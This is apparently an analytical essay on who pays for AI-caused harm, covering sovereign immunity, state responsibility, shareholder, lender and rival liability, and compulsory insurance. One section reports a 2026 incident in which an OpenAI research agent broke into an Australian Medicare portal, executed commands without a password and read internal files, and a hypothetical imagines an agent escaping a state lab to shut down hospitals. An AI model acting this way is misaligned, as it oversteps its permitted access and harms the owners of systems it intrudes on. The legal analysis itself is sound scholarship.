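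Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, American courts can't hear a claim against a foreign state unless an exception applies. In *State of Missouri v. The People's Republic of China*, Stras (2024), writing for a federal appeals court, explained that two exceptions might have helped Missouri. One covers injury or damage that happens in the United States but excludes discretionary decisions, as the domestic law does. The court held that China's choices were discretionary, including its decisions to allow large gatherings in Wuhan and to act against doctors who shared information.

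The other exception covers commercial activity that has a direct effect in the United States. Missouri's losses from the virus were too indirect, because an infected person had to travel, the virus had to spread to Missouri, and officials there had to issue stay-at-home orders before businesses closed. Only the claim about masks survived, because a private trader could also buy up and sell goods, and doing so led directly to the shortage.

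China didn't appear in court, and in March 2025 a judge ordered it and the other defendants to pay about $24.5 billion. Dodge (2025) explains in *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit* that the judge accepted Missouri's estimate of $8.04 billion in lost tax revenue up to 2051, added the extra cost of protective equipment and tripled the total under competition law. Dodge, a law professor, calls the calculation fanciful because it doesn't separate the effects of hoarding from those of the rest of the pandemic.

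Collecting the judgment is harder than winning it was, because a foreign state's property has its own immunity. Missouri can seize property belonging to the Chinese state only if China used it for the hoarding. It also can't take the assets of Smithfield Foods, a pork producer with Chinese owners, because Smithfield was not a defendant. Dodge doubts that Missouri will ever collect anything.

The dispute has since grown. Mississippi won a similar default judgment for $25 billion in November 2025, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit*. In 2026 Hubei province and the Chinese Academy of Sciences hired an American law firm and asked the judge to throw out Missouri's judgment, according to Chiang Rai Times' *China Hires Top U.S. Law Firm to Fight $24.5 Billion COVID-19 Ruling* (2026). Missouri replied that they were too late. China was still trying to overturn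 the judgment in early November, when a court in Wuhan began hearing a countersuit for defamation. The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026) puts the Chinese claim at about $53 billion, more than twice what Missouri won. If countries respond to one unpayable judgment with another, the judgments give neither government much reason to be careful.

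A lawsuit over harm done by an AI system could sometimes avoid the problem of indirect harm. Suppose an agent escaped from a foreign state laboratory and shut down American hospitals. Nobody would have to carry it across a border, so its effect might count as direct. If the laboratory had been selling access to the agent, the commercial exception could apply. A secret military laboratory would be harder to sue than one with paying customers, although it might well be more dangerous.

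The exception for injuries in the United States would be less useful. In 2017 an American appeals court rejected a claim by a man in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. The court held that the exception applies only if the whole wrong takes place in the United States, and the spying had begun abroad. A claim over a runaway AI agent that started on a foreign server would face the same objection.

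A state keeps its immunity from foreign courts even when it has committed atrocities. Italian courts allowed victims of Nazi massacres and forced labour to sue Germany, which admitted the crimes. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, ruled by twelve votes to three that Italy had violated Germany's immunity. It reasoned that immunity determines whether a court may hear a claim, so the seriousness of the wrong makes no difference. Italy's constitutional court later refused to apply this ruling, and in 2022 the Italian government created a fund to pay victims itself.

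### When one state must pay another

A government can bring a claim against another government under the law of state responsibility. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed the standard statement of that law, a set of articles, in 2001. Courts treat much of the articles' content as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty. A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

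The actions of soldiers, ministries and other state bodies count as the state's own, even when they exceed their orders. A private company's actions count only in limited cases, such as when the state has given the company governmental powers, directed or controlled the conduct, or later adopted it as its own. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua but was not responsible for all their abuses, because it had not controlled the particular operations. Funding an AI company or buying its models would therefore not make the company's accidents the state's own acts.

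A state that ran the AI system itself could not easily blame the machine, because its officials chose to build and operate the system, and those choices are state conduct. It is harder to establish whether they breached an obligation, and a state doesn't owe money merely because its lawful conduct hurt another country.

If there was a breach, the state owes full reparation. It must restore the earlier situation as far as possible, compensate for the remaining damage, and make amends for what money cannot repair, for example by apologising. The articles set no upper limit, but awards can be far smaller than the claim. The Democratic Republic of the Congo claimed more than $11 billion from Uganda over its invasion and occupation, and in 2022 the ICJ awarded it $325 million, about 3% of that amount.

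A claimant also needs a court with the power to decide the case. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. The United States refused to pay Nicaragua after losing the 1986 case, and Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991. A victim state could instead retaliate within limits, perhaps by suspending a trade obligation, but this is realistic only for a country with some power over the offender.

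### The duty to control private companies

A state can be responsible for failing to control a private company, even if the company's actions are not attributable to the state. Lawyers call the state's obligation a duty of due diligence. It resembles a negligence rule, because the state has to make a reasonable effort but does not have to guarantee success.

The classic case concerns a private metal smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to send the dispute to a tribunal. Canada had already agreed to pay $350,000 for earlier damage, and the tribunal added $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it held that no state may let people use its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another country, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It also set emission limits for the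 smelter that varied with the season and the weather. These limits probably mattered more than the money, because they prevented future damage.

In 2001, the International Law Commission applied similar principles to other dangerous activities in a second set of articles, which is not a treaty either. The articles require a state to authorise such activities in advance, have the risks assessed, and notify countries that could be harmed. They expressly cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, which is how many people describe advanced AI. But they cover only cross-border harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. Harm from a pathogen designed with AI would seem to qualify, but data theft probably would not.

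The ICJ extended the duty in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It said that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. It also said that a government could break international law by failing to limit emissions from fossil fuels, including by granting exploration licences or subsidies, and that one country can be responsible even when many others contributed to the same harm.

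That last point could matter for AI, because laboratories in several countries might add to the same danger by racing each other. But the opinion is not binding, and it rests partly on decades of environmental treaties and scientific reports. AI has no comparable body of law, and governments disagree much more about the danger. A claimant would also have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between a government's failure and the damage, which could be as hard as proving that the company caused it.

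### A satellite and a reactor

States have accepted a much stricter rule for objects that fall from space. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a country that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if the country was careful. The rule also covers launches by private companies. If a SpaceX rocket launched from Florida falls on a town in another country, that country can claim compensation from the United States without showing that American officials did anything wrong.

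In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed roughly C$6 million of it. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

Eight years after the satellite crashed, the Chernobyl reactor exploded and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Several governments had to destroy food and compensate their own farmers, and Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some farms until 2012. Yet no state pursued a claim against the Soviet Union.

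| | Cosmos 954 | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Damage abroad | Contaminated land in northern Canada | Contaminated food and land in many countries |
| Treaty that bound the Soviet Union to pay | Yes, with strict liability | No |
| Soviet payment to other states | C$3 million | None |

The Soviet Union had not joined the treaties on liability for nuclear accidents, so a claimant would have had to rely on the vaguer duty of due diligence. Some affected countries had reactors of their own and may not have wanted to set an expensive precedent. The size of the damage probably discouraged claims too, since a government is far more likely to pay a claim for C$6 million than one for billions.

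States could sign a similar treaty that made each of them strictly liable for AI systems developed or run on its territory. Every government would then have a financial reason to supervise its companies, and victims would not have to prove what the government had failed to do. But the countries with the most advanced AI would have the most to lose by signing. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were the main space powers, and each had good reason to expect that the other's debris might land on its territory. The United States and China might see AI similarly if they came to fear each other's accidents as much as each other's progress.

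### The agent in the Australian health portal

A small accident in June 2026 shows how these rules would apply to AI. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for the company when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to early on 19 June, Australian time. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian government body.

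The agent got the portal's server to carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and complained about the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

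On these facts, the breach is not attributable to the United States, because OpenAI is a private company that was training its own models. A government contract or voluntary government testing would not be enough to change that. The breach would be attributable only if American officials had directed or controlled this activity, or later adopted it as their own.

Australia would have a slightly better argument that the United States had failed to supervise OpenAI, but it would probably still lose. Governments disagree about whether a general duty of due diligence applies to computer networks. The US government told the United Nations in 2021 that it had not found enough evidence of such a duty in how states behave. Australia has said that a state that knows of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory should take reasonable steps to stop it. Even that duty might not cover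 a private company's mistake. It also requires the state to know of the act, and OpenAI itself learned of the breach only in August, so American officials could hardly have stopped it in June.

Australia could argue instead that the United States should have required companies to assess and control such agents before running them. That resembles a state's duty to require prior authorisation for dangerous activities, but the damage was probably too slight to support a claim. If an agent caused a long power cut in Sydney, the harm would be serious and physical. The American government would also find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because Australia's complaint has put it on notice.

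If an American government agency had been running the same agent, attribution would be much easier, but the courts would be harder to use.

| | OpenAI runs the agent | A US government agency runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the breach attributable to the United States? | No | Very probably |
| Could Australia sue over it in Australian courts? | Yes, OpenAI has no immunity | Probably not |
| Could it sue in American courts? | Yes, if it could show a legal wrong and a loss | Probably not, since the harm occurred abroad |
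| Could the ICJ hear a claim against the United States? | Only with American consent, and only over poor supervision | Only with American consent |

Australian law lets people sue a foreign state over death, injury or damage to physical property, but only if the state's act or omission took place in Australia. Non-public files on a server are not physical property, and an American agency would have been running the agent from the United States.

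For an accident of this size, a private company is therefore easier to hold to account. OpenAI could cover the cost of any repairs to the portal many times over, and a court could order it to pay. Australia can also regulate the company directly. Its government already wanted an AI safety law, and Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the case for introducing one in 2027.

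## Would making shareholders, lenders or rival firms pay reduce the risk?

The law could make an AI company's shareholders, the lenders and suppliers that finance it, or its rivals pay the damages that the company cannot. This would probably make the company more careful, as long as those who had to pay could see what it was doing and influence it, but it would do much less to slow a race.

### Piercing the corporate veil

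Courts usually pierce the corporate veil, making owners pay a company's debts, only if the owners have used the company for fraud, mixed its money with their own, or left it with far too little money for its business. Thompson, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, calls veil piercing the most litigated issue in corporate law. Yet Hansmann and Kraakman report that he found no case in which a court made the shareholders of a public company pay this way.

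Courts can be reluctant to make shareholders pay even when one person owns the whole business. In a 1966 New York case, Carlton ran taxis through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. One of the cabs injured a pedestrian. The court held that splitting up the fleet was not enough to make Carlton personally pay the damages that the company and its insurance couldn't cover.

Oil shippers have used the same method. In 1990 the US Oil Pollution Act effectively removed the limits on their liability for spills. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that some shippers then prepared to put each tanker in its own company. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. The act came near the end of that period, so it can't explain the whole rise. Other reactions were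 easier to connect to the act. For example, some refiners began waiting until oil reached their plants before taking legal ownership of it.

### Charging shareholders in proportion to their shares

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay any accident damages their company can't cover, in proportion to their holdings. If a hotel fire leaves $200 million unpaid, an investor with 5% of the hotel's shares owes $10 million. Under the rule for traditional partnerships, she could owe the whole $200 million if the other owners had no money. Under the proportional rule, she has no reason to investigate her fellow shareholders' wealth, and a share carries the same liability whoever owns it. These two features address much of the worry that unlimited liability would make shares hard to trade.

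Shareholders could not avoid liability by selling their shares after an accident. Whoever held the shares when victims filed their claims would be liable, or whoever held them when managers learned that claims were very likely, if that came first. Later buyers would owe nothing for that accident.

Subsidiaries would offer no protection either, because a parent company is a shareholder. Hansmann and Kraakman reject rules that would apply only to parent companies, because a parent could easily avoid them. If the law covered only wholly owned subsidiaries, for instance, a parent could sell 5% of the shares to someone else.

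Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion causes a $10 trillion catastrophe and hands over everything it has. If its shareholders are liable for the rest, they owe $9 trillion, or $9 for every dollar of shares. The table uses invented holdings to show how much more victims might collect.

| Shareholders | Value of shares | Amount owed | Amount victims could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension funds and other American savers | $400 billion | $3.6 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
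| Chip and cloud companies | $200 billion | $1.8 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Founders and staff | $200 billion | $1.8 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| Foreign investors whom American courts can't reach | $200 billion | $1.8 trillion | Nothing |
| Total | $1 trillion | $9 trillion | $5.5 trillion |

Victims could collect up to $6.5 trillion, including the company's own $1 trillion. If the managers in the earlier worked example took all $6.5 trillion into account, they would raise spending on care from $23 billion to $42 billion, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 1% to about 0.15%.

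These figures are optimistic. Shareholders' promise to pay is worth least when a disaster has also hurt their other investments, as with the double liability of American bank shareholders. Chip and cloud companies might lose much of their value if a catastrophe turned governments against AI. Hansmann and Kraakman also assumed that even a catastrophic judgment would rarely exceed five times a public company's value. At five times, an investor with $5,000 of her $100,000 portfolio in the company would lose $25,000, including her stake. If a $1 trillion company caused $16 trillion of harm, she would lose $80,000.

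Schley calls limited liability a "phantom problem" because it is hard to find victims whom companies have failed to pay. Asbestos victims are an exception. The manufacturer Johns-Manville put most of its value into a $1.7 billion trust for victims. By 1991 the trust had spent its money on 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the rest were worth an estimated $6 billion. Even if unpaid victims are hard to find in other industries, that is weak evidence about AI, since the harm that worries people most hasn't happened.

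A better objection is that scattered shareholders can't control managers. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that managers respond to the share price, which would fall if investors thought they might have to pay for a disaster. In the example, a 1% risk of owing an extra $5.5 trillion would take about $55 billion off the company's value. They add that if shareholders' losses never influenced managers, there would be little point in making public companies pay damages.

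### Would the shares move out of reach?

Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, argues that the capital markets would defeat the proposal to make shareholders liable. People whom courts can't reach would pay more for the shares of a dangerous company than people who might have to pay its victims. The shares would therefore move to investors in countries that refuse to enforce the judgments, or to small holders who owe too little to be worth pursuing. Companies could also raise money by selling convertible bonds, which can be exchanged for shares, because bondholders would not be liable.

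This objection could defeat the case for making shareholders pay. If everyone except the founders and staff sold to foreigners beyond the courts' reach, the total at stake in the example would fall from $6.5 trillion to $1.1 trillion, and the risk would rise back to 0.9%, almost as high as under limited liability.

Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability*, answer that a court could treat convertible bonds as shares if a company was plainly using them to avoid liability. A federal law could bring all the claims from one disaster before a single court and make shareholders who refused to pay cover the cost of collection. To deal with foreign owners, they suggest that in dangerous industries at least 60% of shareholders (an illustrative figure) should be American residents, institutions with substantial American assets, or investors from countries that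 have agreed by treaty to let American courts pursue them.

That rule would help, although it counts founders and staff as residents even if they couldn't pay. In the example, founders, staff and American savers hold 60% of the shares. If foreigners beyond the reach of enforcement bought the other 40%, $4.7 trillion would still be at stake, and the risk would be about 0.2%. Enforcement is therefore difficult but not hopeless, at least for a company whose home country wants to enforce the rule.

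Suing shareholders one by one would still be slow. LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, says it would take thousands of lawsuits. He proposes instead to make whoever controls a company liable for the harm it causes, which would usually take only one lawsuit. After a catastrophe, this would raise much less money than suing all the shareholders, since even a very rich founder tends to hold most of her wealth in the company that has just failed. But it would make the person best able to prevent the harm liable for it.

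Verstein proposes making the state where a company incorporates bear the costs of limited liability, so that states have a reason to write better rules. This might work for ordinary accidents. But Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, has an annual economic output of only about $100 billion, so it too would be judgment-proof against a $10 trillion catastrophe.

### Making lenders and suppliers pay

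A lender that had to pay for its borrower's accidents would have a reason to insist on safety before lending. Some evidence comes from the US Superfund law, which courts in various cases interpreted to make the customers, lenders and parent companies of waste firms pay for toxic sites. In the 1970s many of the firms that disposed of hazardous waste were small and had hardly any capital. By 1991 the industry had fewer, larger firms with much more capital, according to Hansmann and Kraakman. However, another law had required waste firms to hold minimum assets or insurance, so it is unclear how much lender liability contributed.

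Lender liability can also make accidents more likely, as the economist Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995. A lender that can't see how careful its borrower is can protect itself only by charging more. An accident would bankrupt the borrower, so it pays the higher charge only if there is no accident. The borrower therefore has less to gain from avoiding an accident.

Suppose an owner with no money of her own borrows $100 million for a project that earns $200 million, or nothing if there is an accident. Taking care costs her effort worth $7 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. Lenders compete, so each charges just enough to break even.

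| What the lender must pay after an accident | Repayment due if there is no accident | What the owner keeps if there is no accident | Value of care to the owner | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $111 million | $89 million | $8.9 million | 10% |
| $100 million | $122 million | $78 million | $7.8 million | 10% |
| $200 million | $175 million | $25 million | $2.5 million | 20% |
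| $400 million | No loan | – | – | No project |

If the lender must pay $200 million, it would have to charge $133 million even if the owner were careful. She would then keep only $67 million. Care would be worth just $6.7 million to her, so she wouldn't take it. The lender anticipates this and charges $175 million. If the lender must pay $400 million, nobody will lend. That protects the public if the project was too dangerous anyway, but it also stops some projects that would be worthwhile with care.

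A liability of $100 million gets victims some money without making the owner careless. Marcel Boyer and Jean-Jacques Laffont (1997) similarly concluded that lenders should often pay only part of the damage when they can't observe what borrowers do. Full liability works much better when lenders can observe this. The lender in the example could offer to charge the owner $133 million on condition that she took care, and she would accept because she would be better off than if she were careless and paid $175 million.

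The chip and cloud companies that finance AI developers know more about them than an ordinary bank would. A cloud provider can see roughly how much computing power a developer uses and can cut off its access, although it may not know what the resulting model can do.

Suppose a cloud company worth $4 trillion had to pay what a developer worth $1 trillion could not. If the cloud company could control the developer's precautions, the two would act like one firm with $5 trillion to lose. In the worked example, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 1% to 0.2%. Without that control, the cloud company would charge the developer about $40 billion for a 1% chance of losing $4 trillion. That charge would leave the developer with about $960 billion to lose instead of $1 trillion, and the risk would rise to 1.04%. The danger that Pitchford identified is therefore slight when accidents are rare and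 the developer is rich. It would be more serious for a start-up with little money of its own.

A bigger problem is that cloud companies earn more when their customers train larger models, and some build competing models. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it and supplies it with computing power. Liability would give Google a good reason to check Anthropic's safety, but also an excuse to inspect its rival's plans or withhold chips.

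The law can also discourage lenders from monitoring their borrowers closely. In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested that a lender might be liable under the Superfund law if it was involved enough to influence how a borrower handled waste. This gave banks a reason to stay out of their borrowers' safety decisions. They still had that reason after 1996, when Congress protected lenders that took no part in management. A rule for AI would work better if it let cloud companies reduce their liability by checking their customers rather than by ignoring them.

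### Making rivals pay

Friedman calls his proposal for rivals "shared residual liability". He models it on American guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers help pay a failed insurer's claims. American nuclear operators also share the cost of a large accident.

Each company's share of the bill would depend on how risky it was. A formula could estimate that risk from the company's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI, much as the agency that insures American bank deposits charges riskier banks more. Because these mostly measure size, a company that doubled its safety testing would still owe the same share unless the formula also counted precautions.

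The formula would also stop mattering in the largest disasters. Suppose five companies are worth $2 trillion each, which together is close to the total for the five real companies in the earlier table. If one of them caused $4 trillion of harm, the other four would split the unpaid $2 trillion, with safer companies paying less. If the harm were $10 trillion, every company would lose everything, however safe it was.

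In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman mainly hopes that companies would watch each other, since each would stand to lose from the others' mistakes. They might agree on safety practices and let outsiders audit them. Friedman also expects them to share tools for controlling AI systems, which companies now have little reason to develop for their rivals. They could set up a joint insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done, and give better cover to members that met higher standards.

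The obvious objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the cost. Friedman replies that rivals would pay only after the responsible company had run out of money, so that company would have just as much to lose as it does now. He adds that the judgment-proof problem is already a form of moral hazard at the public's expense, and that his scheme would move the cost to rivals, who can do more than the public to reduce the risk.

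The reply is sound, but it means that the scheme depends on rivals' influence over each other's precautions. In the worked example, a company worth $2 trillion spends about $30 billion on precautions and runs a 0.5% risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Shared liability would give it no direct reason to spend more, because its rivals would pay any extra damages. If the five companies could fully control each other's precautions, each would spend $46 billion and the risk at each would fall to 0.1%.

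Friedman also considers making rivals pay sooner, so that the responsible company survives. That company might be best able to repair the fault, and if it failed, foreign competitors might hire its staff and buy its technology. But making rivals pay sooner would bring back the moral hazard. If rivals paid everything above $1 trillion, the company worth $2 trillion would have only half as much to lose, and its risk would double to 1%. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the responsible company must repay, which would restore much of its incentive to be careful if it earned enough afterwards.

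### Would rivals slow down or protect each other?

Suppose each company in the earlier two-firm example has $1 trillion to lose. With or without shared liability, the extra risk from its own system then costs it only $20 billion, while it gains $400 billion from speed. Each company therefore still hurries if it acts alone.

Shared liability could make a binding agreement to slow down more attractive. If both companies slowed down, the prize would come a year later, which would cost each of them $30 billion on average. Each would avoid the $20 billion it expects to lose because of its own system, but that alone isn't enough for them to agree. Under shared liability, each would also avoid the $20 billion it expects to lose because of its rival's system, so slowing down would leave each company $10 billion better off.

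Such an agreement would need auditors who could detect cheating and a penalty large enough to deter it, because a company that secretly hurried would still gain about $380 billion. The companies might also need an exemption from competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to delay their products. For companies that want to slow down together, that exemption could matter as much as the liability. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal without one but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

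Rivals could also respond by protecting one another. After an accident, a company that might have to pay $0.5 trillion if the victims won would want them to lose. It would prefer that its engineers not testify, though they may be among the few people who understand what went wrong. Companies would also have more reason to lobby together for liability shields. Reducing the share owed by any company that had reported a danger before the accident might counteract some of this.

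Established companies would also want to keep newcomers out. A start-up with $10 billion would add almost nothing to the money available but could still leave the others owing trillions of dollars. Excluding it might reduce the number of competitors in the race, but it would also give established companies a safety argument for protecting their profits.

The scheme works only if courts would hold the responsible company liable, as Friedman acknowledges. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) proposes a model bill that could make this easier, under which states would impose strict liability on the most advanced developers for catastrophic harm. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that tort liability is inadequate for such systems and in some ways harmful, and that government bodies or neutral experts should investigate and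 reduce the risks beforehand. Shared liability could operate alongside such regulation, and official inspections would help rivals check that others were keeping their promises.

Foreign rivals are harder to include in a shared-liability scheme. If an American company raced a Chinese company that was outside it, neither would have to pay for the other's disasters, so the scheme would give them no new reason to agree to slow down. An agreement among American companies might also break down if they feared that the Chinese company would overtake them.

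The United States could require foreign developers to join before they sold AI services to Americans. Hansmann and Kraakman suggested a similar rule that would require companies from countries that kept limited liability to post a bond or prove they had enough insurance. A company that wanted American customers might accept, but one that served only its home market or published its models for anyone to download would have much less reason to join.

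## Would compulsory insurance reduce the risk?

An insurer could pay damages that an AI company couldn't afford, and unlike a shareholder or a rival, it would agree to do so in advance in return for a premium. Compulsory insurance could make companies more careful about accidents costing up to a few tens of billions of dollars. It would do little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe costing trillions, because insurers don't have enough money to cover one.

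### When cover helps and when it hurts

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance, so the law would have to require it. Shavell finds that the effect on care depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the company is.

Two hypothetical firms haul dangerous chemicals. One has assets of $100,000 and the other has $270,000. A spill would do $1 million of harm. Precautions costing $8,000 a year cut the annual chance of a spill from 5% to 2%, which reduces expected harm from $50,000 to $20,000 a year. The work is worth $40,000 a year to each firm. That exceeds the expected cost to society if the firm takes precautions ($28,000, including the precautions), but not if it doesn't ($50,000).

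Without compulsory insurance, precautions would save the smaller firm 3% of $100,000, or $3,000, so it doesn't take them. The larger firm takes them because they save it $8,100.

Now suppose each firm must hold $1 million of insurance, and insurers charge a premium equal to the expected payout. If insurers can check whether a firm takes the precautions, a firm that takes them cuts its premium from $50,000 to $20,000. Both firms then take the precautions, and both stay in business.

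If the insurer can't check whether a firm is careful, the firm pays the same premium either way. Suppose the law requires $500,000 of cover. A spill would still bankrupt either firm, but paying the premium leaves it with less to lose. Even if the insurer trusted the larger firm and charged it only $10,000, the firm would have $260,000 left. Precautions would then save it $7,800, which is less than they cost, so it would stop taking them. The insurer would foresee this and charge $25,000.

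A minimum-asset rule avoids this problem. If only firms with at least $250,000 in assets could operate, the smaller firm would close and the larger one would remain careful.

| Rule | Smaller firm's risk of a spill | Larger firm's risk of a spill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2% |
| $1 million of cover, insurer sees precautions | 2% | 2% |
| $500,000 of cover, insurer doesn't see them | 5% | 5% |
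| Minimum assets of $250,000 | Closed | 2% |

Asset rules and insurance rules can both exclude firms whose work is worthwhile. If the smaller firm's work were worth $60,000 a year, society would gain from it even without precautions, but the asset rule would still forbid it. An insurance rule excludes anyone who can't afford the premium. Shavell thinks this matters less for companies, because they can borrow against their future profits. He therefore favours full compulsory cover for companies when insurers can observe how much care they take and the victims are not the companies' own customers.

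Even when an insurer can't observe a firm's precautions, compulsory insurance makes the firm pay for the risk of its activity. If no precaution could reduce the 5% risk, $1 million of cover would cost $50,000, and a firm would rightly continue only if its work was worth more than that.

### How nuclear operators guarantee payment

Nuclear power is the closest precedent, because a reactor can do far more harm than its owner could pay for. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when many people thought nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactor owners must take on all liability to the public, up to a cap, and give up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Several layers of funding cover this liability.

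| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | Insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same owners | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

Owners pay a retrospective premium only after an accident has happened somewhere. They have to pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so victims of a very large accident might wait more than six years for all the money.

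The primary insurance comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium in 2025 at about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has exhausted the primary insurance, so nobody knows how well the second layer would work.

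Critics call the American cap on nuclear liability a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and has cost the public more than $90 billion. The cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, leaving about $42 billion uncovered. If a site had a one-in-10,000 chance of such an accident each year, the uncovered expected harm would be $4.2 million a year, nearly three times the average site's premium of $1.5 million. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

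The act also weakens an owner's incentive to prevent accidents that cost less than the cap. An owner worth $10 billion that caused a $16 billion accident at its only reactor would owe less than $170 million, because insurers and other owners would pay the rest. Without the act, it could lose its entire $10 billion. Even with the act, the owner would lose the reactor, and government inspectors would still watch it, but the act is much better at compensating victims than at deterring owners from taking risks.

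### A similar system for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI models should carry compulsory insurance for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be strict, exclusive (nobody else would be liable for the same accident) and capped to keep premiums affordable.

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation, argues in support of its own model bill that victims can't prove it when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. The institute adds that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller businesses that can't test or fix the model. Exclusive liability, which would make only the developer liable, would prevent that. But it would also protect the chip and cloud companies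 that finance developers, so lawmakers could not combine it with a rule that made those companies pay.

Trout also expects insurance to counter the optimism about risk that can put a company ahead in a race, because the company would have to pay a premium, before any accident, based on the insurer's estimate of the danger.

The cap could make a rich developer less careful. Trout argues that a cap does little harm if it is well above what the company could pay anyway, and suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would not make companies more careful. But the company in the earlier worked example has assets of $1 trillion and could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the catastrophe would destroy $600 billion of its value even without lawsuits, a $200 billion cap would leave it with $800 billion to lose. Its risk would rise from 1% to 1.25%, even if the insurer saw every precaution. A cap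 above the company's wealth would avoid this, but no insurer could cover that much.

### When insurers can act as regulators

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

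Insurance can help most where companies would otherwise take far too little care. This is likelier for catastrophes that hurt strangers than for faults that drive away customers. Several further conditions then affect whether insurers will make the effort:

- Their customers are a few large companies, so close inspection is worth its cost.
- Each policy is large enough for a claim to hurt the insurer.
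- The law is stable and makes it clear who must pay.
- The insurer specialises in the industry, and ideally belongs to the companies it insures.
- Competitors can't copy its safety work and then undercut its prices.

American Nuclear Insurers meets most of these conditions. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and charges more where it finds problems. Insurers in other fields have sometimes reduced claims without reducing harm. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about their customers' security. Strict liability makes such concealment less useful, because a company that hid its carelessness would still have to pay.

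Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot of good in advanced AI, but only if the government designs the requirement carefully.

| Feature | Requirement Trout expects to achieve little | Requirement Trout recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophic risks, with no exclusions for them |
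| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including the company's own subsidiary | Outside insurers with strong financial ratings |

The ban on using a subsidiary matters because a company that insures itself pays the premium to itself, and no outsider inspects it. Trout expects few insurers to offer much more than $500 million of such cover voluntarily. The government should therefore encourage developers to form their own insurer and, if they refuse, force insurance companies into a pool.

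### Would there be enough money?

Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, even by combining policies, and concedes that insurance would do little about the largest developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe. The worked example illustrates how small the effect would be. The table assumes that the insurer sees every precaution and charges a premium equal to the expected payout.

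| Cover required | Annual premium | Risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% |
| $2 billion | $20 million | 0.998% |
| $20 billion | $196 million | 0.98% |
| $1.1 trillion, equal to the capital of all American property and casualty insurers | $5.2 billion | 0.48% |
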